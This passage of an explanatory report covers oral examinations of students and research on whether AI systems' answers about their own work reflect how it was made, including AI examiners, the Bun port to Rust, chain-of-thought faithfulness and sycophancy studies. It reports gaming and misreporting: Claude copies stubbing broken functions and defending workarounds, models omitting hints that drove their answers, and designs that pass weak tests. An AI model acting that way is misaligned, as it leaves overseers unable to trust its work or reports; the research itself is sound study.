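In the first exercise, students wrote a function that joins a musical note to its pitch number, so that G and 4 become G4. In the second, they used one loop inside another to print countdowns for three rockets. Automated tests checked each program, and students then typed short answers to two or three questions about it.

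| Question | Wrong answers, program passed its tests | Wrong answers, program failed |
|---|---|---|
| What are the function's two parameters called? | 1 of 71 (1%) | 3 of 11 |
| Where do their values come from on the test page? | 19 of 71 (27%) | 8 of 11 |
| How does returning a value differ from printing it? | 16 of 71 (23%) | 7 of 11 |
| What does your outer loop do? | 13 of 65 (20%) | 1 of 3 |
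| What does your inner loop do? | 15 of 65 (23%) | 2 of 3 |

About a third of the students with working programs got at least one question wrong on each exercise. Several said that their inner loop printed "Lift off!", but the line that printed it was outside that loop.

Wrong answers to the first set of questions predicted worse results later in the course. Among students whose function worked, those who answered everything correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who got something wrong. They also attempted more of the exercises at the end of the course, 75% against 33%. After the rocket exercise, the gaps were much smaller and could have been due to chance. Students who had taken programming courses before also tended to answer better, so prior experience may partly explain the later results.

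The wrong answers probably include some from students who did understand. One wrote that a printed value "can't be accessed", which is false as written but true if the student meant that the rest of the program can't use it. Many of the students were not native English speakers. The system also accepted any answer, and the questions counted for less than 0.4% of what a student needed to pass the course, so some students may not have tried hard.

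Other research has found that people can write working code without fully understanding it. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) cites a study by Kennedy and Kraemer in which some university students wrote working programs but were unsure about their own code. AI assistance may widen this gap between performance and understanding. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, improved programmers' performance on existing code without a matching improvement in their comprehension of it.

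### The return of oral examinations

Some universities have responded by questioning students in person. The Los Angeles Times' *Perfect homework, blank stares* (2026) describes an oral defense in a biomedical engineering class at Cornell and seminars that pair written papers with oral exams at the University of Pennsylvania, which is one of a small but growing number of universities that run workshops for teachers on oral exams. At the University of California, San Diego, an engineering professor began a three-year study during the pandemic on how to give oral exams to large classes. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) reports that business schools are also reviving oral defenses.

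The main obstacle is staff time. Scale was the most consistent objection at *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a workshop on assessment in computing. In one introductory programming course, 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute exams each.

In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) instead used an AI examiner in an operating systems course of 247 students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Students were allowed to write their programs with AI help. The examiner read each student's code and asked three questions about specific lines, making them harder or easier depending on the previous answer. Students typed their answers and had 16 minutes. A second AI model graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the transcript. The AI models cost at most $1.37 per exam on average.

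On the exercise that the whole class took, students' oral scores had almost no correlation with their code scores (−0.07), but a correlation of 0.42 with their average grades in the rest of the degree. The course's automated tests, used on the other two exercises, hardly distinguished between students, since at least half of them scored 100. One possible explanation is that when students can use AI, you can't tell much about a student from the quality of their code, though Sarne and colleagues point out that they didn't test this.

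Oral marks can agree more closely with a written exam. *Oral exams in introductory statistics class with non-native English speakers* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.80 between an oral midterm and a written final, but the class was very small.

A single oral exam is a fairly unreliable measure. At Bar-Ilan, the correlation between a student's scores on two exams was only 0.31. In the course with 628 students, which used human examiners, it was 0.34. The Bar-Ilan exams covered different exercises, and a student may have understood one better than the other. The AI grader contributed little to the variation. When the researchers ran it five more times on each of 50 transcripts, all five scores were within 5 points of each other for 44 of the transcripts. This test doesn't show whether a second conversation with the same student would go the same way.

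Human graders are often less consistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a British clinical examination for doctors in which the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail decisions. It also cites a study of 28 graders in introductory programming who showed almost no agreement despite sharing a marking guide.

### An oral exam given by a voice agent

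Panos Ipeirotis teaches a course on managing AI products at New York University. His students submitted thoughtful project reports, but when he questioned them in class, many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes the spoken final exam they built in response. They gave it to 36 students in late 2025 and 37 in spring 2026. Ipeirotis told WHYY's *Perfect homework, blank stares* that he wanted to know whether students knew what their team had done, had let teammates do the work, or had outsourced it to AI.

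Students took the exam at home, at any time in a nine-day window, and recorded themselves on a webcam. One AI voice agent checked the student's identity, and a second asked about the project. It asked what the product's main measure of success was, and which other measure might get worse if the team pushed that one too hard. It also asked whether a false alarm or a missed case would do more harm, how that error would affect a user, and whether the business would still make money if the cost of running the AI doubled. A third agent then discussed a case from the course, such as Netflix's recommendations. The exams averaged 22 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second.

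Three AI models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, graded each transcript. They gave 0 to 4 points on each of five criteria: framing the problem, metrics and costs, risks and ethics, designing experiments, and communication. Each model first graded alone and had to quote the transcript to support every score. It then read the other two models' grades and reasons and could revise its own. Finally, one model combined everything into a grade out of 20.

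In the first group, the three models initially gave identical scores 29% of the time. After reading each other's reasons, they agreed 74% of the time. In the second group, agreement rose from 49% to 86%. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that some of this increase may come from models moving toward each other rather than toward the right score, although they saw models support their scores with evidence. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded the first 36 exams. Their marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but the instructor accepted most of the stricter scores after reading the models' reasoning and quoted evidence, so his judgment wasn't an independent check.

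Grading cost about $0.29 per student in the first group and $0.96 in the second, where a more expensive model combined the grades. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice agent. If a course used the subscription's full allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, including grading. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders would have cost about $750 for the first group, or $21 per student.

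The first version had several faults. The agent asked two or more questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and one student complained that it continued after being asked to slow down. The team cut the rate to 11% by adding a program that detected these turns and made the agent rephrase them. When students asked the agent to repeat a question, it often reworded the question in a way that changed its meaning. After a five-second pause, it interrupted to ask whether the student was still there, and students still found the interruptions stressful when the team raised the limit to 15 seconds. Students also found the agent's voice, which was copied from a professor's conference speech, aggressive.

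The agent was also bad at choosing cases at random. It was told to pick one of eight, but chose the property company Zillow in six of the first seven exams. After the team removed that case, it chose predictive policing in 14 of the next 22. Students who heard about this could have prepared the right case. The team later had ordinary code make the choice.

A more basic limitation is that the agent had only a summary of each project and couldn't open the student's slides or report. It could notice when two answers contradicted each other, but had few ways to tell whether an answer contradicted the submitted work.

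### Coached students who pass

A student can prepare by having a person or an AI system explain the work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos aren't worried about this, because a student who has rehearsed enough to handle any follow-up question has learned the material. Sarne and colleagues are more cautious and try to avoid questions that a student could answer from an explanation read shortly before the exam, since such answers may show only a good memory. Which view applies depends on how far the follow-up questions go beyond the explanation. A student who has memorized why a program waits 10 seconds may not know what would happen if it waited 20.

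Live help is harder to guard against. Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that if a student naturally repeated answers an AI system gave through a headset, neither the transcript nor the video would reveal it. A friend could also help from outside the camera's view. At Bar-Ilan, students took the exam in a dedicated room, on a computer that blocked other programs. The room had no supervisor, but the instructor watched about five minutes of each recorded hour and found no violations. This makes cheating less likely but doesn't rule it out, because most of the footage went unwatched.

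Even an unprepared student may not do very badly in an oral exam. One Bar-Ilan student couldn't explain a command that ended a loop, claimed that the loop kept running, and then asked for a different question, saying they had not written that line. The system alerted staff that the student might not be the author, but gave the student 69 out of 100. The oral exam counted for three quarters of the grade and the code for the rest, so a code score of 85 would have brought the final grade to 73. Another student's code looked machine-written, but the student explained it step by step and scored 92. This was the intended result, since AI assistance was allowed.

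Challen and Zilles had AI models play students in their typed exam to test whether bluffers could pass. Some simulated students knew the material to varying degrees. Others knew nothing and confidently made things up, tried to get the answers from the examiner, or gave one-word replies. At first, the students meant to know nothing sometimes showed real knowledge, because the models had learned about the topic in training. The researchers therefore invented a topic, an ecology method called the Korvath Procedure, and gave each simulated student only the facts it was supposed to know. All 11 types of student received the intended grade, which was a fail for every bluffer.

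This is encouraging, but the researchers revised the system until it gave the right grades, so the result doesn't predict how often a real bluffer would pass. The bluffers also knew nothing, whereas a coached student knows part of the answer. And the AI model that judged the answers had correct ones to compare them with, which an examiner asking about original work usually doesn't have. When Challen and Zilles reviewed real students' exams, they found that the grading needed to do more to credit only ideas that came from the student rather than from the examiner's questions.

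### Students who understand but do badly

In the first New York group, 83% of the students who answered a survey found the exam more stressful than a written one. The share fell to 63% in the second group, after the team fixed some of the faults. Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the stress, because all nine respondents who had taken an oral exam before found this one more stressful. But some students with special arrangements for anxiety said the AI examiner was less stressful than a typical exam.

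One international student said the difficulty was sometimes "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than knowing the material. Students who stammer face a similar problem. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that universities will penalize them if examiners reward fluency instead of understanding. But in the small statistics class, students with higher scores on an English test tended to do worse on the oral exam. Only seven students reported their English scores, so this could easily be chance.

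Typing avoids some of these problems, since students can revise an answer before sending it. Bar-Ilan also let students choose between Hebrew and English. Students who typed more still got higher scores, with correlations of about 0.4, perhaps because students who understand their code have more to explain or because the grader favors long answers. Controlling for answer length reduced the correlation between oral scores and average grades from about 0.42 to 0.35, so length explains only part of that correlation.

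Appeals and second attempts can correct some mistakes. Five Bar-Ilan students appealed their oral results, and staff accepted all five appeals. Students who retook an exam scored a median of 11 points higher. Some had probably learned more in the meantime, and others had been unlucky the first time, since most of those who asked to try again had disappointing scores.

No one knows how often either error occurs because, outside the simulations, examiners don't know which students understood their work. To find out, researchers could have some students write a program and give others a finished one to study for an hour, then test whether an examiner who doesn't know which students wrote their program can tell the two groups apart.

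### Which questions work best

Teachers have good reasons to ask about a changed requirement. Someone questioned about the payment service from the earlier example can memorize a definition of "timeout", but they need to know how both programs behave to say what would have to change if the ledger could take a full minute to reply. *Faster but Not Wiser* recommends asking students to respond to a hypothetical change in requirements, and participants in the computing workshop discussed having students modify their own homework during the exam. Bar-Ilan's examiner could also ask what the code would do with a different input or after a proposed change. But Sarne and colleagues compared scores for whole exams, so their results don't show whether these questions worked better than the others.

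The Finnish results allow a rougher comparison. Asking for the names of the parameters was almost useless, because nearly everyone with a working program could copy them from the code. Asking where the values came from was much better at separating the students, as 27% of those whose programs worked answered wrongly, compared with 73% of those whose programs failed. The question about returning and printing, which is close to asking for a definition, did almost as well, at 23% and 64%. Only 11 students had programs that failed, so the difference between these two questions means little.

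In a third exercise from the same course, students answered questions about the whole of a program, a piano that recorded the notes a user played. When asked which parts ran as the page opened, 42% were wrong. Only 9% were wrong about how the program stored the notes, a question they could answer by saying "in a list". Just 33 students answered these questions, and the researchers treated the results as exploratory.

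### Whether the answers reveal flaws in the code

These exams measure understanding, and a poor answer is often about code that works. In one Bar-Ilan exam, the examiner asked why a student's program didn't print its output inside a signal handler, a function that runs when the operating system interrupts the program. The student had made the right choice, because printing there is unsafe, but said the reason was that it made the signals easier to count and the code easier to maintain. The examiner gave the answer 3 out of 5, which was a fair score for the explanation but not evidence of a fault in the program.

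Bar-Ilan's oral scores were unrelated to its code scores, so a teacher who used the oral scores to decide which programs to inspect would have done about as well by choosing at random. But the code scores came from an AI model that read the code without running it, varied little between students, and covered matters such as missing files and unchecked errors as well as correctness. They did not measure how well the parts fitted together, so poor answers could still be linked to global flaws. Student exercises may also be too small to show such a link.

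The Bar-Ilan examiner could drop its planned topic to ask about a flaw, but it found the flaw by reading the code. Reading the code also revealed a fault that the teachers had introduced in a file they supplied with the third exercise. The AI model that only read the code wrongly deducted points from students for this fault in 148 of 216 submissions. The course later gave the points back.

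## Do an AI's answers about its work reflect how the work was made?

Examiners in an oral defense assume that an author's answers draw on the same understanding that shaped the work. If an engineer set a 10-second limit because she wrongly believed the ledger always replied within a second, she should still believe it when an examiner asks about slow replies, and her answer should reveal the mistake behind the design.

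People's answers about their work don't fully reflect how they made it either. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often invent plausible explanations for their own behavior. But a doctoral candidate at least took part in the work and remembers much of it. An examiner questioning an AI system first has to work out who took part.

### Who wrote the new Bun?

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes translating Bun, a tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Over 11 days in May 2026, Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to about 64 copies of the AI model Claude working at once. He was the only engineer supervising them. He estimates that the work would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. Anthropic, which makes Claude,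 owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the project looking good, though he also describes what went wrong.

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory and recorded the results in a shared table. The copies that translated the 1,448 files followed the guide and the table. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two looked for faults, and another corrected them.

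No one involved is an obvious candidate for an oral defense. Sumner chose the approach and read a lot of the code. The copy that translated a given file had information about that file and the guides, but probably little about the other 1,447 files. Every copy had the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, but those contain no record of the translation. The guides recorded many of the decisions that made the parts fit together, but an examiner can't question a document.

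Spacecraft have many authors too, and a review board can call in the power engineer and the operations planner, who remember what they did. A copy of an AI model normally stops when its task ends, and its context (all the text it was working from) is lost unless somebody saves it.

One of the 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke) in the port of Bun came from a temporary number. The original program stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048. The translated code used blocks of 64, with a comment calling the number a stand-in until a later phase. The number stayed at 64, and the most filenames Bun could handle fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The copy of the AI that wrote the comment could presumably have told an examiner that the number was temporary, but a copy working on the later phase might have known nothing about it.

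### A working record or a fresh copy

An AI author's answers about its work therefore depend on the text available to it. A copy that still has its working record can look up the instructions it received, the files it opened, the results of its tests and the reasoning it wrote down. If someone has saved the complete record, the same model can load it later and be in nearly the same position. A fresh copy that has only the finished artifact is in the same position as any other reader, except that it reads quickly and has the same training as the author.

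Either copy can trace a €40 charge through the payment service, because the code contains the answer. Their answers may differ when the examiner asks why the service waits 10 seconds. A copy with the record may find that it measured the ledger's response times, or that it took the figure from an example. A fresh copy can only suggest why an engineer might choose 10 seconds, and it may present its guess as the actual reason. Questions about process helped separate liars from truth-tellers in the interview experiments, but they are of little use with a fresh copy.

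But a fresh copy may be better at finding faults. Sumner gave his reviewing copies only the code changes, without the reasoning behind them, and told them to assume the code was wrong. He thinks a copy that has written some code is biased toward getting it accepted, much as a human author is. He doesn't measure this bias, but the reviewers did catch serious faults. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection and then released the memory the connection was using. The library closes connections a moment after the call, so it would have used the released memory and then tried to release it again. Each half looked reasonable and the code compiled. The reviewer found this global flaw without asking the author anything.

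A fresh copy may also share the author's blind spots. Another regression came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, but Rust's "debug_assert!" leaves that code out of the version that users receive, and here that code was necessary. Two copies had reviewed every line before it went in, and neither stopped this one. They may have misread it in the same way as the copy that wrote it, or they may have overlooked it.

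### How a model said it added 36 and 59

Even a copy with a complete record may misreport how it reached a decision. A faithful explanation reports what actually produced an output, rather than giving a plausible account made up afterwards. To test this, researchers need evidence of what produced the output that is independent of the model's account.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got such evidence in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by tracing computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. They built an approximate replacement for the model from units that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and mapped how those units influenced one another. They tested many of these maps by suppressing the matching activity in the real model and checking whether its output changed as predicted.

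When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two gives 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its reply described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. They traced that conversation too and found the same two processes.

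Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. It learned to produce explanations like the many descriptions of carrying the 1 in its training text. It developed its actual method because that method gave right answers, so its explanation may not match what it does.

The example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often. The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The model also worked out the sum without writing anything down, whereas newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer. An AI system that builds a payment service may leave pages of this reasoning. If those pages record what influenced the design, an examiner could learn from them how the work was made.

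### Whether models mention the hints they use

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers have asked it a multiple-choice question, then asked again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and its reasoning should mention the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

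*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports those figures, describes a similar test of 12 models with publicly available weights, some released as recently as early 2026. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Another AI model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The table covers the 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer. The sixth kind of hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and rarely had any effect.

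| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge it more often. The models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to their own earlier choice or to an expert's opinion. An engineering team may likewise keep a 10-second limit because it used one before or because a senior colleague prefers it.

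The percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. He thinks this may be because his hints were more explicit, his judge counted more responses as acknowledgments, or the model had changed. Scoring his own data with a different method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

The comparison between a model's reasoning and its final answer may matter more for an oral defense. Young searched both for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "grader", and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. The search is crude, because these words can appear without any admission that the hint changed the answer. But an examiner who read only the final answers would have missed most of the mentions, which is a good reason to give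 examiners the working record.

Young asked the models to choose an answer, not to say what had influenced them, so leaving out the hint was not necessarily concealment. They might have mentioned it if asked directly, but his experiment didn't include that question.

Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions instead. In one sign of unfaithful reasoning, a model gave the same answer to two questions that logically required different answers, and justified it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length reasoned faithfully more often than others, but not always.

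### Can a model inspect its own states?

A model's answers about how it made its work would be more reliable if it could observe its own internal states instead of inferring them. Philosophers call this privileged access. A hungry person, for instance, doesn't need to watch their own behavior to know they are hungry. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Across the range of settings, it generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a request for a factual sentence. The model seemed to have privileged access to its temperature, but anyone who saw the request could have made the same guess.

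Some other results are more favorable. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior and a second model to predict the first one's behavior from examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it used information its past behavior didn't reveal. But Song and colleagues found that a model's statements about grammar matched the probabilities it assigned to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assigned. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from a new set of tests that leading models do have privileged access to how they will behave, though the ability doesn't carry over easily from one task or model to another.

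*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested introspection by changing a model's internal states directly. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time.

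Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking an author about a design decision. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity just before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. This suggests that the model checked its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant to write the word, which is what an examiner would want an author to do when asked about a line of code. But the evidence covers only single words in short conversations, and Lindsey stresses that failures of introspection "remain the norm".

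Researchers disagree about what the injection results show. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected a moderate share of injections and never reported an injection when there was none. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models could detect that something was wrong but couldn't reliably identify what, and often guessed common, concrete words such as "apple".

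Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which they pushed the model toward a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its internal activity. Four models with public weights often still reported that a concept had been injected into their internal activity, even when the instructions explained the difference. The models may have detected that something was unusual without recognizing whether someone had interfered with their internal activity. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

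No model in these experiments was asked why it chose a particular design. Better introspection also wouldn't help a fresh copy of a model explain the original decision, because that copy was never in the state that produced the code.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

Examiners also ask authors to explain the concepts behind their work. This is a reasonable shortcut with people, since someone who can state the rules of a haiku can usually recognize one, and someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake in every poem. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams work because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways. If an AI model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, a correct answer is weaker evidence that it understands the concept.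 They call this false appearance of understanding "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that supposedly impressed a Russian empress.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they misjudged whether an example fit it a little over a quarter of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. They also failed 40% of the tasks that involved writing a new example and 40% of those that involved editing one. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

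The researchers also had models produce examples and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether those examples fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks for concepts it had defined correctly. A model can therefore give consistent answers and still misapply a concept, so an examiner who only looks for contradictions may miss the problem.

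These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues also used examples, not human test scores, to argue that people who knew the definitions wouldn't make the same mistakes. Still, their results are a good reason to give an AI author a specific case to work through. If a model correctly says that a retry is safe only when the receiver can recognize repeats, the examiner should still ask what the ledger it wrote does with a repeated charge.

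### Checking the answer instead of trusting the account

An examiner may not need a faithful explanation. "I carried the 1" is a false account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 95, but it is a valid way to show that 95 is right, and anyone can check it by hand. The examiner can likewise check a model's claim that the ledger rejects repeated charges against the code, without knowing what happened inside the model when it wrote the program.

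This reply works for claims about what the artifact does, if the examiner can check them quickly. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when it doesn't exactly match the model's internal computation.

Checking an answer against the artifact doesn't work for claims about things outside it. The payment service's code contains the number 10 but no evidence that anyone measured the ledger. To check a claim that someone did, the examiner needs the test log. If nobody kept the log, the examiner can't tell an invented measurement from a real one.

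The reply also fails when an explanation leaves out something important. Suppose a model sees that the acceptance test never delays the ledger by more than five seconds, and designs the payment service to pass that test. It then tells the examiner that the service retries failed requests and logs every attempt. Both statements are true, but checking them won't reveal the double charge that occurs when the ledger is delayed by 12 seconds. The hint experiments measured this kind of omission. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

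An examiner can also use a faithful account to decide where else to look. If a copy of Claude had accurately reported that it replaced "assert" with "debug_assert!" because the two looked equivalent, Sumner could have searched for every place it made that change. If it had instead claimed to have considered each case separately, he would have had less reason to search.

A model can also write explanations faster than a person can check them. While fixing compiler errors, some of Sumner's copies replaced broken functions with empty ones, and some wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to assume that any workaround needing a paragraph of justification was wrong and to reject it, rather than evaluate each defense. He reports that both behaviors stopped within a few hours.

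## What happens when AI systems are questioned about their own output?

Researchers have mostly questioned AI systems about work much smaller than a codebase or a thesis, such as one fact, a short explanation or a program of a few lines. Questions expose errors at that scale, but they can also make a model give up a correct answer. When an AI system has written a whole research paper, reviewers have generally judged the paper by reading it.

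### One model cross-examines another

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) adapted courtroom cross-examination to test claims made by language models, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". An examiner model wrote questions about a claim, and the model that had made it answered them. The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds before deciding whether the claim was correct. It had no outside sources, so it relied on its own knowledge and on conflicts among the answers. In the Hera example, the model later answered that the god of marriage was Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

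The same model can act as both examiner and examinee if given different instructions. When ChatGPT examined ChatGPT, it asked an average of seven questions per examination. The researchers tested the method on four collections of factual questions, running each examination three times and taking the majority verdict. The examiner caught 76% to 84% of the false claims, and 82% to 87% of the claims it rejected were false. Just asking ChatGPT whether it was sure worked much worse. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this caught 18% of the false claims, while cross-examination caught 81%.

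ChatGPT did worst on the PopQA question set, where only 45.6% of its claims were correct. At the published rates, out of 1,000 such claims the examiner would catch about 457 of the 544 false ones and wrongly reject about 68 of the 456 true ones. A claim that passed would have an 18% chance of being false, down from 54%. Passing the examination is therefore far more informative here than it was for the fluent author in the earlier invented example.

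Other parts of the procedure may explain some of the success. Between 9% and 15% of examinations ended without a clear verdict, and the researchers counted those as rejections. They also attribute a large improvement to the follow-up questions. With GPT-3 on one set of questions, the F1 score, which combines the share of false claims caught with the share of rejections that were right, was 78 with follow-ups and 68.3 without. But the 78 came from a majority vote across three examinations, while a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also ran only once, repetition helped far more than the follow-ups did.

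### False beliefs that agree with one another

Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations to see why some failed. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also given other wrong answers during the examination. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight corners. When asked how many corners an octahedron has, the model answered eight again and added that three edges meet at each. These answers were consistent with each other, but they describe a cube. An octahedron has six corners, with four edges meeting at each.

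The researchers suggest that in such cases the model has learned mutually consistent falsehoods. An examiner who can only compare answers will have trouble finding the error, just as two engineers who misunderstand a system in the same way will confirm each other's answers.

Deliberately wrong answers were easier to catch. When the researchers told the models to produce them, ChatGPT later rejected between 87% and 99% of its own. A made-up answer is likely to conflict with the model's normal answers, whereas an unintended mistake may be consistent with them. But some of the made-up answers, including one that placed Fontenay in Antarctica, were absurd, which may also have made them easier to reject.

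These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and detection rates may be quite different for current ones. The agreement problem is less easily explained by the models' age. An AI system that designs both the payment service and the ledger on the assumption that the ledger always replies quickly can answer every question about them consistently, even if that assumption is wrong. An examiner of code can at least check the code as well as the answers, while the examiner in these experiments had only the answers.

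### Yes-or-no questions about an explanation

Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Examiner*, questioned a model about its explanation for an answer. Their program first breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements with a subject, a verb and an object. It then selects statements that bear on one of the possible answers, preferring pairs in which the object of one statement is the subject of the next. A language model turns these into a yes-or-no question. The program also determines which reply would be consistent with the explanation, so it can flag any other reply as a contradiction.

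In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction, and a Sikh guest at the same table is handing out flyers about a cause. Asked "Who is giving?", the model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then chose the Sikh guest. One of the program's follow-ups was "Is donating items giving?" The model's choice implies that the answer is no, so a yes would expose a contradiction. An attentive reader would already have noticed that the explanation doesn't support the choice.

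The researchers tried several versions of the program on 20 explanations, all from one model, Flan-UL2. Three people rated each follow-up question. To get full marks, a question had to be able to reveal a contradiction, and the program had to predict the consistent reply correctly. The best version got full marks for 45% of its attempts and failed to produce a usable question and prediction in 30%. A language model working alone got full marks for 38% and failed outright in 7%, but more than half of its attempts were weak questions. Villa and colleagues prefer outright failures to weak questions because software can detect and discard the failures.

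The questions got worse when the program was asked to write more of them. Averaged over the different versions, the share of questions with full marks fell from 37.5% when the program wrote one question per explanation to 21.7% when it wrote three. An explanation of a few sentences may not contain three things worth asking about. Longer explanations tended to lead to better questions, but the longest in the study had four sentences, so the pattern may not hold for a long design document.

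The ratings covered only the questions, not how often Flan-UL2 contradicted itself when answering them or how many of its wrong choices those contradictions would have exposed. Even perfectly consistent replies would not establish that the explanation was faithful.

### Correct answers that a challenge destroys

When an AI system takes back a claim under questioning, the claim may still have been correct. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how a small Qwen model and a small Llama model responded to pushback on their answers. The pushback was either a simple challenge or an appeal to authority, emotion or social pressure. Qwen changed 41.8% of its right answers to wrong ones and Llama changed 43.1%, but they corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers, respectively.

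If a model like this Qwen gave 100 answers, 80 of them right, and an examiner challenged every one, the model would change about 33 right answers to wrong ones and two or three wrong answers to right ones. That would leave about 49 right answers.

The models' retractions are a poor sign of error for the same reason. The models gave up correct answers about as often as the 9- and 10-year-olds did under cross-examination, so their retractions are at best about as informative as those children's.

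Small models may be unusually prone to changing their answers under pressure, but larger ones do it too. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 frontier models in about 760,000 replays. Each replay presented a question, an answer the model had committed to and one scripted line from the user. The researchers also ran each replay without that line, because a model may change its answer even without pressure. They object to reporting a single rate of changed answers, because it counts corrections and capitulations alike. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without writing out any work.

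The wording of the challenge also mattered. A model's rank among the 11 when users asserted the opposite answer barely predicted its rank when they challenged the answer without asserting another. A company that finds its AI author keeps its answer when told "No, the ledger does lose charges" therefore can't assume it will do the same when asked "Are you sure?" On yes-or-no questions, pressure shifted the models toward "no" regardless of the question, which could produce false contradictions in a procedure like the one Villa and colleagues designed.

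Asking the question again later helped with the cross-examined children but may not help with an AI model. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that a challenge containing no new information turned correct answers into wrong ones, but that neither such challenges nor repeating the question corrected wrong answers.

A better remedy may be to take the dispute out of the conversation. According to *Who Flips?* (2026), Kim and Khashabi found that models often defer to a counterargument in conversation even when they can pick the correct answer from the two side by side. They also found that a more detailed rebuttal can make a model more likely to give in, so thorough preparation by an examiner may make this problem worse. If an AI author retracts its claim that the ledger rejects duplicates, the examiner could show the claim and the retraction to a fresh copy of the model without saying which came first.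 For code, though, it is usually easier to send the ledger the same charge twice and check whether it rejects the second.

### Questions about short programs

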